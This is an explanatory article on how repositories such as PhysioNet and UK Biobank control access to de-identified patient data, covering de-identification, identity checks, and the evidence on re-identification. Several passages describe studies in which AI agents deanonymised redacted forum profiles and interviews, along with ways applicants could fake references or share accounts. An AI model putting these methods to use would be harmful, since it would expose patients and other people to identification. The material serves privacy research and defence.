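# Credentialed access to restricted hospital datasets: identity checks, ethics training and data use agreements as safeguards for AI research

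## What restricted hospital datasets are and how a researcher gets access

A restricted hospital dataset is a collection of patient records that a hospital or research body has stripped of names and other direct identifiers and shares with outside researchers on certain conditions. The records are participant-level data, meaning each patient has their own row or rows, unlike the totals and averages in a published table. Much medical AI research uses such data. Under credentialed access, a repository shares the records with anyone who passes its identity and training checks and signs its data use agreement, without judging the merit of their project. The agreement is a contract that sets out how the data will be used and protected and prohibits sharing it.

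The best-known example is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of databases that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) builds with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. MIT distributes it through PhysioNet, an online repository of medical data.

### What MIMIC-IV contains

The current release, MIMIC-IV version 3.1, covers adults who came to the hospital's emergency department or one of its intensive care units between 2008 and 2022. It includes 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Although the dataset is named for intensive care, only 65,366 of the patients received it, while 141,175 went no further than the emergency department.

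For patients who stayed in the hospital, the database has laboratory results, microbiology cultures, prescriptions, the medicines nurses gave, doctors' orders, moves between wards, and billing codes for diagnoses and procedures. For intensive care patients, it also has infusions, fluid balance and vital signs charted at the bedside. Companion databases hold discharge summaries and radiology reports, emergency department observations, and chest X-rays. All these databases use the same patient numbers, so a researcher can link a patient's X-ray to their blood tests from the same week.

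The hospital's institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, approved the sharing and waived informed consent, so the hospital did not ask these patients for permission.

AI researchers depend on MIMIC largely because so few hospitals offer anything like it. Hospitals built their record systems for treatment and billing, and preparing the records for outside researchers is slow, expensive work that earns little academic credit. In *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, Merchant describes how Tom Pollard, now PhysioNet's technical director, was a doctoral student around 2009 at a London hospital system that produced plenty of data but had little of it ready for research. Pollard found MIMIC online and based much of his dissertation on it. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor whom Merchant interviewed, says that when data are slow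 and expensive to get, researchers abandon their risky ideas first.

Tripathi, Roy and colleagues (2026), for example, used MIMIC-IV records in *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* to score how closely treatment followed guidelines in 2,438 episodes of sepsis. They used a small language model to sort 1,691 drug spellings and trade names into categories, and found that patients received antibiotics within an hour in only 13% of episodes. That calculation requires timestamps to the minute for thousands of very sick people. The team works in a computer science department in Alabama and ran everything on a single graphics card.

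### How PhysioNet grew

PhysioNet is two decades older than MIMIC-IV, and its practices date from a time when the data were much less sensitive. The project began with the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, 48 half-hour heart recordings in which the makers had labelled every beat. Clifford (2026), in *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models*, recalls that the team sent the database to about 100 sites on magnetic tape and had mailed some 400 copies on CD-ROM by the end of the 1990s. In 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded a website where anyone could download the recordings, along with software and tutorials.

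Electronic health records came later. Contributors added most of the datasets after 2020, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*. By June 2025, the site had 215 databases, plus more than 150 others that require credentialed access, by Clifford's count. The number of accounts has risen even faster. ORCID (2022), the organisation that issues identification numbers to researchers, reported just over 49,000 in May 2022; PhysioNet now reports more than 250,000 registered users in over 180 countries. Many of them presumably use only the open data, so fewer have access to MIMIC. Thomas Heldt, an MIT professor quoted by Merchant, says researchers in AI and machine learning now dominate the user community.

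The staff who vet these people belong to one university research group. In 2022 they were reviewing about 350 applications a week.

### De-identification and the Safe Harbor rule

In the United States, the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) limits what hospitals and insurers may do with health information that identifies a person. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to de-identify this information. A qualified expert can analyse the dataset and certify that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital can follow a checklist called the Safe Harbor method, which the makers of MIMIC used.

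Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier for patients and for their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, email addresses, social security numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints, full-face photographs and any other unique code. The hospital must remove any location more specific than a state, but it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must reduce dates to the year and put all ages over 89 into a single group. The hospital must also not actually know of a way to identify someone from what remains.

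Applying the rule on dates literally would remove information that intensive care research depends on, such as whether a drug came before or after a blood test. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) instead shifted all of each patient's dates by a single random offset, as they explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. A stay in 2012 might appear in 2158, but a four-hour gap between two measurements is still four hours. Each patient has a different offset, so two people who appear to have arrived in 2130 may have arrived years apart. The database also gives a three-year band for the true date, such as 2011 to 2013, so that researchers can allow for changes in medical practice.

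Free text is harder to de-identify because a name can appear anywhere in a doctor's note. The team ran two published algorithms over the text, replaced anything either one flagged with three underscores, and then had people review the results.

HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains after either method, and the next section discusses how much. Once data meet the standard, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts their use or disclosure, so it would allow the hospital to post MIMIC-IV on an open web page. PhysioNet and the hospital chose to add the identity check, the course and the signature as safeguards, and their legal force comes mostly from contract.

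Pseudonymised data are de-identified data in which each person keeps a code that the data holder can link back to them. HIPAA allows a hospital to attach such a code to de-identified records, provided that it does not derive the code from information about the patient and never discloses how to reverse it. UK Biobank, a British study of half a million volunteers, has to use pseudonymised data because it keeps adding new hospital records to the files of people who joined years ago. To a researcher, pseudonymised data look the same as other de-identified data, with a number at the start of each row. British and European law treats pseudonymised records as personal data in the data holder's hands, because the holder can link them back to individuals.

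### Four tiers of access, and repositories that approve projects

PhysioNet lets the contributor of a dataset choose among four levels of access, though its editors may insist on a stricter one.

| Tier | What the user must do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing | Software, and data with little privacy risk |
| Restricted | Register and sign a data use agreement | More sensitive data that do not call for vetting of each person |
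| Credentialed | Pass the checks on the person and sign the agreement | De-identified clinical records, such as MIMIC-IV |
| Contributor review | All of the above, plus a project plan that the contributor approves | Data that may serve only specified research uses |

Restricted and credentialed users of PhysioNet promise much the same things. The opening clauses of its Restricted Health Data Use Agreement match those of its Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement, including promises not to identify anyone and not to share access. The credentialed tier adds some assurance about who the user is.

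Only contributor review involves a decision about the research itself. Other large repositories make that decision for every applicant. Researchers who want UK Biobank's data must describe their project, and UK Biobank decides whether to approve it. It also charges a fee, which IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that compared the main biomedical datasets in 2026, puts at £3,000 to £9,000 for a project's first three years. For the NIH's controlled-access data, which is mostly genetic, the applicant states the intended use, an official at the applicant's institution also signs the request, and an NIH committee decides whether to approve it.

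All of Us, the NIH's own large volunteer study, is closer to PhysioNet than to the group it is often put in, because it clears the researcher, who may then start several projects. IntuitionLabs lists it as free to registered researchers. The main difference from PhysioNet is that researchers analyse the data on the programme's own computers.

Sometimes both models apply to a single study. PhysioNet carries measurements computed from the Bridge2AI-Voice project's voice recordings, but the recordings are held elsewhere. PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) directs anyone who wants them to an access committee and warns that the applicant's institution will have to sign off.

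Reviewing each project lets reviewers refuse a bad purpose and puts on record what the data were for, so that a different use is plainly a breach. It also takes time and money, a burden that is heaviest for students and researchers in poorer countries, the people PhysioNet's founders most wanted to reach. And reviewers learn little from a proposal about what will happen to the files afterwards. UK Biobank approved projects one by one, and its data were still exposed in 2025 and 2026.

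### From account to download

Suppose a doctoral student in Lisbon wants to train a model that predicts kidney failure in intensive care patients. She starts by opening a PhysioNet account, which requires an email address and takes a few minutes.

Next she applies for credentialing, the identity check. She describes herself and her research, and a PhysioNet staff member reviews the application to see whether she has a legitimate interest in the data. Under MIT's instructions for MIMIC applicants, she must name her supervisor as a reference because she is a student, and PhysioNet may email the supervisor to confirm. She can speed up the process by adding a university email address or linking an ORCID profile that shows her affiliation.

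A separate check covers training. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* send her to the CITI Program, a provider of online courses in research ethics, for a course on research that uses only data or specimens. She registers there as an affiliate of MIT, though she has never been near the place, because that makes the course free and lets PhysioNet confirm her record directly with the provider. Then she uploads the training report. (The certificate, which many applicants send instead, will not do.)

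According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, approval usually takes one to two weeks. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned of significant delays after staffing changes in the group.

Since July 2025, PhysioNet has also blocked certain datasets for people who connect from, or have affiliations in, China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries, to comply with a US Justice Department rule on bulk personal data. Lisbon, where the researcher lives, is not affected.

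Once she has both approvals, she opens the MIMIC-IV page, reads the data use agreement and signs it. She can then query the tables through a cloud service, which MIT recommends, or download them to her own machine. A classmate who wants to help must go through the whole process separately, since PhysioNet does not allow users to share the data within a team or a class.

PhysioNet has not inspected the computer where the researcher will store the files, and nobody will review what she produces from them.

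### The Five Safes

Data custodians have a standard framework for describing arrangements like this one, called the Five Safes. It goes back to a 2003 proposal to the board of the UK Office for National Statistics for a facility where academics could analyse confidential survey and census-type records. The proposal had four headings, and a fifth, safe data, came later. According to the UK Data Service, which runs a similar secure facility, UK health data bodies adopted the framework in 2020.

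The framework's website, *The Five Safes*, presents it as five questions. Is the project an appropriate, lawful and ethical use of the data (safe projects)? Can the users be trusted to behave properly (safe people)? How much could the records themselves disclose (safe data)? Does the place where people work on the data limit misuse and mistakes (safe settings)? Could the published results reveal anything about an individual (safe outputs)?

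HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework*, from the national institute for health data research, advises treating each of the five safes as adjustable rather than all-or-nothing. A custodian who is lax on one can make up for it by being strict on another. For example, a statistics office may let researchers see quite revealing records if they work in a locked-down system and staff check every table before it is released.

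PhysioNet's controls on MIMIC are uneven by this measure. PhysioNet relies heavily on safe data, through de-identification, and a fair amount on safe people, through credentialing and the course. Its control over projects is light, since users simply promise to use the data only for lawful scientific research. For settings and outputs, it relies almost entirely on the user's word. A secure environment, where approved researchers analyse data without taking a copy away, would strengthen control over settings and outputs but be somewhat less convenient.

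### Six threats

Whether such a balance is reasonable depends on what might go wrong, and a safeguard that stops one threat may do nothing about another. Six threats recur in the following sections.

1. The impostor gets an account with a false name or a false affiliation. Credentialing exists mainly to prevent this.

2. The careless user is a genuine researcher who means no harm and leaves patient records where others can find them. It is an easy mistake to make. PhysioNet's users agree to publish the code behind their papers, and a folder of code may well have a data file in it.

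3. The dishonest approved user passes every check truthfully, signs the agreement, and then sells the records or tries to work out whom they describe. An identity check cannot catch someone who really is who they claim to be, though it does establish whom to pursue.

4. The unapproved person with a colleague's access has never applied at all. A student borrows a supervisor's password, or a new member of a laboratory finds MIMIC already on the shared drive. Usually nobody involved thinks of it as a breach.

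5. The outside service that receives the data is typically a commercial language model. A researcher sends it a discharge summary to classify, and the company that runs the service may store the text. PhysioNet tells users who do this to make sure of zero data retention, meaning that the service keeps nothing after it has answered, but it has no means of verifying what the company does.

6. The model that retains the data is one that somebody has trained on the restricted records. If it has memorised some of them, a person who obtains the model may be able to extract patient information without ever having passed a gate. For this reason Johnson and colleagues ask researchers to treat any model they derive from MIMIC as sensitive, and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the records.

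## What de-identification leaves exposed

Removing the name from a patient's record makes it harder to find, but someone who already knows a few facts about the patient, such as their age, their sex and an operation they had, can search for records that match. If only one record matches, it is probably the patient's, and the searcher can read everything else in it. Working out which real person a de-identified record describes is called re-identification.

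### How few facts it takes

The searcher's chances depend on how many other people share the facts. A rough estimate is:

expected other matches = number of people × the product of each known fact's frequency

A fact's frequency is the share of people it is true of. The table applies the formula to a dataset the size of UK Biobank, whose volunteers' birth dates span about 400 months. The figures for the operation are only illustrative.

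| What the searcher learns | Share of people it fits | Other people expected to match so far |
|---|---|---|
| The person is in the dataset | All | 500,000 |
| Month and year of birth | 1 in 400 | 1,250 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 625 |
| A particular operation | 1 in 200 | About 3 |
| The month of the operation, within ten years | 1 in 120 | About 0.03 |

With about three other matches expected, a searcher who picked one of the matching rows at random would be right about three times in ten. If only 0.03 are expected, there is a 97% chance that nobody else matches. Much of the narrowing comes from dates. Knowing the month of an operation reduces the number of expected matches by a factor of 120, and many people remember when a friend was in hospital.

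Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the facts are independent, but medical facts seldom are. If 1 in 200 of all participants have had a hysterectomy, then about 1 in 100 of the women have, and a searcher looking for a woman should expect about six other matches instead of three. For a hip replacement in a 45-year-old, the formula overestimates the number of matches, because most people with new hips are older. The formula gives an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it can be well off for a particular person. It also assumes that the searcher's memory and the hospital's coding are both correct.

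### The Guardian's test

In March 2026 the Guardian tried this kind of match on a real person. Researchers had accidentally put UK Biobank files on a public code-sharing site, including one with millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants. A volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, which were enough to pinpoint her hospital diagnoses, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

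The test involved one person, who cooperated, so it doesn't show how often such a search would succeed. But the arithmetic suggests that the result was not luck. If the details included the date of the operation, one would expect a single match.

The reporter also knew that the volunteer was in UK Biobank. A searcher who did not know this could mistake another person's row for the volunteer's if both had the same history. If 25 million people in Britain were the right age to join, about 1.3 others would share all the facts in the table, and a match would be right only a little over half the time. Some data custodians and statisticians have argued on these grounds that an incomplete dataset gives the people in it plausible deniability.

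### Studies of uniqueness

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, set out to test that defence. If a random person has a probability p of sharing all the known facts, and the whole population is n people, then:

chance that the person is unique = (1 − p)^(n − 1)

If three people share the same attributes, a match on those attributes has a one-in-three chance of being right. It is hard to estimate how common a combination of attributes is from a small sample without assuming that the attributes are independent. Rocher and colleagues used a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, which estimates how common each attribute is and, separately, how strongly each pair of attributes is related. They tested it on 210 populations from census and survey data. Trained on only 1% of the US census records,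 the model was wrong about 5% of the time when it put a person's chance of being unique above 95%. A searcher can therefore often tell whether a match is reliable, even when most of the population is missing from the data.

In the field's best-known case, the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, using his ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Rocher and colleagues later calculated that Weld had a 58% chance of being unique on those three facts, and that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being right. If the records had also given his number of children (five), that chance would have risen to 99.8%.

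According to the study, 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. But hardly anyone knows 15 census answers about somebody else, and a unique record does not by itself reveal a name. To identify the person, a searcher needs another source, or their own memory, to connect the same facts to a name.

A few details from a medical history can be enough to identify a patient. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) examined a 10% sample of Australians' health records, publicly released by the government, and found that many patients were unique given only their year of birth and their children's dates of birth. Some could be identified by name using public information. Making the data less precise made identification harder only gradually, and substantially reduced the data's usefulness.

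MIMIC-IV is harder to search by date, because its makers shifted the dates and give ages in years. Age, sex and the three-year band for the true date would still narrow 364,627 patients to about 500 if the patients were evenly distributed, and a diagnosis shared by 1 in 200 of them would leave two or three. In practice, hospital patients tend to be old, so the group would be larger for an 80-year-old and smaller for a 25-year-old. The date shift also preserves the intervals between events, so a neighbour who remembers that someone came home from hospital and went back 19 days later could search for that interval.

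### Clinical notes and language models

Free text adds two problems. The more obvious one is that software misses names. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a neural network trained on a different collection of notes found only 39% of the names in PhysioNet's nursing notes. Dictionary-based tools found 97%. MIMIC-IV's combination of software and human review should do better than a single tool, but no such process catches everything.

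Even perfect software would leave the other problem, because the rest of the note is about the patient too. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, studied 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital. They removed the identifiers with a standard tool and trained a small language model to guess six things from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether their area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. The model beat chance on all six and got sex right more than 99.7% of the time. The team then considered an attacker who uses these guesses to filter a full list of patients and picks one of those left at random. They calculated that this attacker would pick the right person at best 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common answer.

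The team estimates that this rate would mean about 170 people in a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV, counting only its roughly 51,000 intensive care patients. But the attacker would not know which 170, would make nearly 300 wrong guesses for every right one, and would need the full patient list to begin with. On the other hand, the attack used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and used nothing a searcher might know about a particular patient.

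More worryingly, removing identifiers made little difference to how well the model predicted a patient's borough. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 83 from the original notes, 78 from the de-identified notes and 59 from the diagnosis alone.

Exact clinical facts narrow down the possible patients much faster. In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used emergency department records from MIMIC to test AI systems that consult outside models about a patient. Another model, acting as the attacker, collected the clinical facts from the outgoing messages and counted how many of the 205,504 patients in the database matched them. With one existing method of consulting, ten or fewer patients matched in 74% of cases. However, the attacker compared the facts with the same database they came from. The experiment is good evidence that the records are distinctive,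 but few outsiders could identify the patients from them, because hardly anyone knows details such as a stranger's blood pressure on arrival.

Identifying a stranger requires public information to match against, and language models that can search the web have made this matching much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The agents also appear to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publication.

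Removing more names may not help much. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities they knew, and asked AI models to identify the people. They then masked named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of the interviews whose subjects models could identify. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Unlike the attack on the New York notes, the models could also judge which of their guesses were likely to be correct. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 89% and 97% of high-confidence answers were correct.

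Lermen and colleagues chose forum users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and Wen and Li chose people who had hosted public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. None of these people were patients, and they were easier targets than most patients would be because their jobs and projects appear on web pages, while laboratory results do not. The patients most exposed to this kind of search are probably those whose illness or injury was public, such as someone hurt in a crash that made the local news.

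### Scans

A medical image can identify someone even if the file contains no text. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) converted brain scans into embeddings, the lists of numbers that an AI model uses to represent an image, then looked for each scan's closest match among the others. With the most revealing model, the closest match came from the same person up to 99% of the time in a group of 69 people and more than 90% in a group of 150. Researchers often remove the face from brain scans, and UK Biobank does so by default. But Bajar and colleagues cite a test in which 66–73% of people could still be identified from the brain itself after the face was removed.

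These groups are very small, and matching gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Linking two scans also reveals a name only if one of them is already labelled with it, as it would be at another clinic that had treated the patient. Even so, Bajar and colleagues point out that the European Data Protection Board's 2026 guidelines treat linkage itself as a failure of anonymity, as they do isolating a person's record and inferring facts about them.

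Chest X-rays, which MIMIC also includes, have the same weakness. In *LAPIS* (2026), an attacker's model compared two pairs of X-rays, one pair from a single patient and the other from two different patients. It identified the same-patient pair about 96% of the time. Altering the images reduced this to 79%, with only a small loss of diagnostic accuracy.

Some attacks of this kind work poorly. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* describes attempts to match photographs of faces to genomes, and reports a low average risk in practice. The success rate was fairly low even when the researchers used people's actual physical traits instead of traits inferred from the photographs.

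### The dispute over how large the risk is

UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), responded to the Guardian's test in a letter telling participants that after 14 years there was no evidence of any of them "being unwillingly identified". He accepted that the possibility "can never be completely removed", but argued that someone would first need specific, matching information that they knew to be personal to the participant. On this view, the test exposed no failure, because the volunteer had provided that information herself.

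A month later, in the BMJ medical journal editorial *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Luc Rocher, who also led the 2019 study, and Morley accused UK Biobank of playing down the exposure. They argue that records containing common demographic and health attributes are often unique, and that the Guardian had needed just two easily known facts. They add that UK law does not depend on whether a custodian calls its data de-identified. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, data are personal if someone could re-identify the people in them using public resources and standard investigative techniques.

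The two sides largely agree on how a match works but disagree about how hard it is to get the outside information. Collins is right that the searcher needs some, but that is true of every re-identification, including Sweeney's. Relatives, colleagues and former partners often know a person's month of birth and that they had a major operation. The volunteer's consent made the test ethical, but a colleague who knew the same two facts could have run the same search without consent. The colleague would then see the rest of the record, which might include a psychiatric admission that the volunteer had never mentioned at work.

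The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. A person who looks up a colleague in a leaked file has no reason to tell anyone, and UK Biobank cannot see searches of copies it does not control. The number of attempts is also unknown, so zero known cases does not give a rate. UK Biobank has missed even more public misuse. When sellers in China advertised its data in April 2026, its own monitoring did not flag the listings, and it learned of them from an anonymous email. The absence of known cases is still some evidence against large-scale misuse, such as publishing a long list of names or blackmailing many volunteers, because that would probably have come out.

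After the attempted sale, UK Biobank set up an Oversight Committee, whose June 2026 report is not entirely consistent on this question. In the covering letter, UK Biobank (2026) tells participants that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information", such as rare occupations or free text in clinical notes. An annex describes more modest steps to reduce the risk. UK Biobank withholds exact dates of birth and the names of hospitals, and gives locations, on request, only to within about a kilometre, or ten in sparsely populated areas. It also acknowledges in the annex that each participant's genetic sequence is unique, though someone would need a second copy, with a name attached, to identify the participant from it.

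The committee did not think anyone had properly measured the risk of re-identification. Despite the many papers on the subject, it found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". It called for a "forensic statistical analysis" that would account for the latest AI models, rare diseases, remote postcodes and participants' social media posts, and recommended that UK Biobank commission outside research jointly with other data custodians.

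*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes one form such a study could take. A custodian simulates an attacker and calculates, for each record, a shortlist of people that contains the right patient with a stated level of confidence. If the shortlist has only three names, the custodian can withhold the record or remove more detail. Guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner includes a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in eleven. The emergency department cases that Wang and colleagues narrowed to ten or fewer patients would exceed that threshold if the attacker had the facts. How often an attacker would have them is much harder to estimate, and is simply assumed in most re-identification studies.

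## Registration, identity checks and exclusion by country

Some patients can still be identified from de-identified records, so it matters who has access to them. To control access, a repository has to verify that an applicant is a real person using their own name, that they are a researcher, and that whoever later logs in to the account is the person it approved. PhysioNet puts most of its effort into checking that applicants are researchers, which also gives it some evidence of their identity. It mostly trusts users to keep other people out of their accounts.

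### What PhysioNet's checks prove

PhysioNet's staff look for signs that a research institution knows the applicant. PhysioNet does not list an identity document, such as a passport, among its requirements.

| Item | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet account | Somebody has a working email address | Everything else |
| Institutional email address | A university or hospital gave this person a mailbox | Whether they do research there, or have since left |
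| Reply from a reference | Somebody at the address the applicant supplied will vouch for them | Who answered, and how well they know the applicant |
| ORCID record | A university or publisher has confirmed a job, degree or paper, if it made the entry itself | Whether the entries the applicant typed in are true |
| Description of the research | The applicant can describe a plausible study | Whether they will carry it out |

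PhysioNet advises applicants to use an institutional email address as their primary one, but does not require it. PhysioNet is in effect relying on universities and hospitals, which check the people they hire and enrol much more thoroughly than a small research group could. This safeguard is weaker because these institutions also give addresses to administrators, visitors and, often, former students.

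The reference is the only person outside PhysioNet who vouches for the applicant, but the applicant chooses the reference and supplies their email address. An applicant could open a mailbox in a professor's name and answer PhysioNet's email themselves, unless staff check the address against the university's website. APTOS, an Asia-Pacific eye-care society, shares medical data under an agreement very like PhysioNet's. Its *Application for Credentialed Access* requires students and postdocs to name their supervisor as the reference and bars all applicants from naming themselves or another student, presumably because some applicants have tried to do this.

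An honest reference may also know very little about the applicant. MIT (2025) told students in a spring 2025 course to choose "Supervisor" on the form and enter the same professor's name. That professor could confirm that they were taking the course, but probably could not predict how each student would look after patient records.

Anyone can open an ORCID profile and fill it in, so a profile alone proves little. ORCID therefore shows where each entry came from. If a university added the applicant's job, or a publisher added a paper, PhysioNet's reviewer can give the entry more weight. References can link their profiles too, which makes a reference harder to invent. In the first 16 months after PhysioNet introduced linking, users linked just over 2,900 profiles, while staff were typically reviewing about 350 applications a week. If that rate held throughout, about one applicant in eight supplied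 a profile.

A change to PhysioNet's public code, *Adds previous credential applications to admin user profile*, lets staff reviewing an application see the applicant's previous ones. It was meant to help with people who had to reapply because they had left something out, but it should also help reviewers notice when an applicant's answers have changed. Reviews have to be quick, because 350 applications a week at ten minutes each would take 58 hours.

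PhysioNet's reviewers used to check an applicant's identity and ethics course on the same form. According to *Forthcoming changes to the credentialing process* (2022), PhysioNet separated the two checks so that different datasets could require different training, such as a course on Australian issues for an Australian dataset. The result of the identity check therefore no longer depends on the ethics course.

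These checks should stop most people with no connection to research, because they would have to invent a consistent institution, supervisor and career. The checks do little to stop someone who works or studies in research and intends to misuse the data. For example, a master's student who plans to sell the data already has a university address, a supervisor and a plausible project, and can use any current language model to improve the project description.

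### Vetting the institution as well as the person

UK Biobank first vets the institution, which it says must have a track record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff then review each researcher's professional history for evidence of high-quality health research, according to UK Biobank's *Apply for access*. UK Biobank also requires an institutional email address, which PhysioNet only encourages.

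UK Biobank also uses sanctions-screening software to check the names of every institution and researcher against government lists of people and organisations it must not deal with. It repeats the screening after registration in case someone is added to a list later. The screening keeps UK Biobank within the law, but it does little to identify people who might misuse medical data, because almost none of them are on a sanctions list. Matching by name can also confuse two people or miss a different spelling.

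Someone with authority to bind the institution, other than the lead researcher, must sign UK Biobank's contract. If something goes wrong, UK Biobank can then pursue an organisation with money and a reputation, whereas a PhysioNet user signs as an individual. The applicant supplies the signatory's details, but UK Biobank refuses addresses from public email services, so an applicant can't pass off a free webmail account as a university's legal office. This check would be less effective against two people in the same department who were willing to sign for each other.

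At the NIH, each institution registers its own signing officials in the agency's grants system, so an applicant can only choose from people the institution has already named. All of Us requires an institution to sign an agreement before its researchers can register. It also sends each researcher to Login.gov or ID.me, which check a photograph of an identity document. This is much better evidence that the applicant is a real person than anything PhysioNet collects.

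After approval, UK Biobank requires each institution to confirm every year that the people with access to the data are correctly registered. It also compares the author lists of published papers with the researchers registered on the project and asks the institution about any names it does not recognise. These people may not have broken any rules, since co-authors who never handle the data do not have to register. This check can only catch unapproved users who publish.

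How well the vetting works is disputed. In 2023 Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, asked medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, to look at UK Biobank's processes. The group says Collins then withdrew cooperation and it had to work from public material. medConfidential's *Annex 4B* (2026) describes a spot check of approved organisations, which found one that was bankrupt and another that seemed to have changed its line of business. A spot check cannot show how common such cases are, but because a track record covers only an institution's past, somebody has to notice when the institution changes.

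medConfidential also argues in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank appears to accept whatever nationality an applicant states. UK Biobank's country rules concern where researchers and institutions are located, so a false nationality would not by itself get anyone past them. It would matter more if UK Biobank began to treat some nationalities differently.

Without endorsing these particular criticisms, UK Biobank's Oversight Committee listed the risk of access by institutions that UK Biobank should never have approved and researchers it should never have registered. The Committee recommended an end-to-end review of the access procedures, with outside help where necessary.

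### The dispute over race-science activists

In October 2024 the Guardian reported that a far-right network had gained access to UK Biobank data. The network was interested in race science, which tries to show that races differ innately in traits such as intelligence, and the newspaper had undercover video of its members talking about data. The charge was serious because UK Biobank does not allow its data to be used for race science, and its vetting is meant to stop such groups.

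UK Biobank denied this in *A message to our participants* (2024). It told volunteers that it had never approved any of the people the Guardian named, and that it had blocked Kirkegaard and a team at the Human Diversity Foundation because they were not bona fide researchers. It also said that a search of the internet and the dark web had found nothing of concern. Its analysts had read part of the transcript, in which the speakers mentioned a type of file UK Biobank does not use. They concluded that the group most likely had summary data, the totals and averages that researchers publish with their papers and anyone may download.

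UK Biobank's strongest point is probably its evidence that Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have the data while he was still trying to get it. People who already have a dataset have less reason to keep applying for it, although they might want approval so that they can publish openly.

The other points are weaker. UK Biobank never approved these people, so they did not get access through the official process, but an approved researcher could have passed them a copy. About 3,000 projects still held downloaded data in mid-2024. Whoever passed on a copy could also have converted it to another file type. The web search is weak evidence too, because UK Biobank's monitoring missed the Chinese listings in 2026.

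UK Biobank asked the Guardian for the full video and transcript but says the newspaper refused, so UK Biobank's analysts never saw the whole conversation. The Guardian's transcript did not prove that anyone had leaked the data, and UK Biobank could not rule it out. The summary-data explanation seems somewhat more likely than a leak.

The case also shows that deciding who counts as a researcher partly means judging their work. UK Biobank knew who these applicants were. PhysioNet's staff could presumably refuse them too, for lack of a legitimate interest in the data, but they would have only a short description of the research to judge by. An applicant with less notorious views could leave them out of that description.

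### Who is at the keyboard

Vetting is of limited use if the approved person lets somebody else use their account. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, usually a code from the user's phone, so a thief who has guessed or bought the password still cannot log in. UK Biobank introduced it after the company that runs its research platform raised alerts about suspicious activity.

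A second login factor works much less well when the account's owner is willing to help. The owner can read out a code as easily as a password, or leave a session open for someone else to use. At least two of the three sets of UK Biobank data listed for sale in April 2026 came from unregistered people using a registered colleague's account. A second factor would have hindered them only if the colleagues had not cooperated.

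Researchers often download data to a remote server, so programs need a way to log in too. In November 2026 PhysioNet released a tool for this. The user types a command on the server, the tool displays a link and a short code, and the user approves the login from a browser on any device. The server never stores the password. For scheduled jobs, the user can create a personal access token, a secret string that the program uses instead of a password.

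Tokens are safer than passwords in two ways. A user can limit a token to downloading data, so that a thief could not use it to change the account, and can cancel one token without affecting anything else. PhysioNet also lists the devices signed in to an account, so a user who checks the list might notice an unfamiliar one. But anyone who copies a download token can download any restricted data its owner can, and researchers sometimes leave tokens in shared notebooks or published code. Approving logins by link is also risky, because an attacker can start a login and send the link to an approved user, who might click it.

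None of these methods identifies the person at the keyboard. An institution could help by connecting research accounts to its own staff login, which would at least close them when people left. Repositories can also monitor for odd behaviour, as UK Biobank's platform provider does, but by the time somebody notices an unusual download, the user already has the file.

UK Biobank has promised to be stricter. When it was planning to reopen the platform after the attempted sale, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that access would depend on full compliance with the rules on training, annual reports and deletion of old data. In November, Caixin's Chinese news report on the incident, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), said that UK Biobank would also review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions, and monitor and punish breaches more actively.

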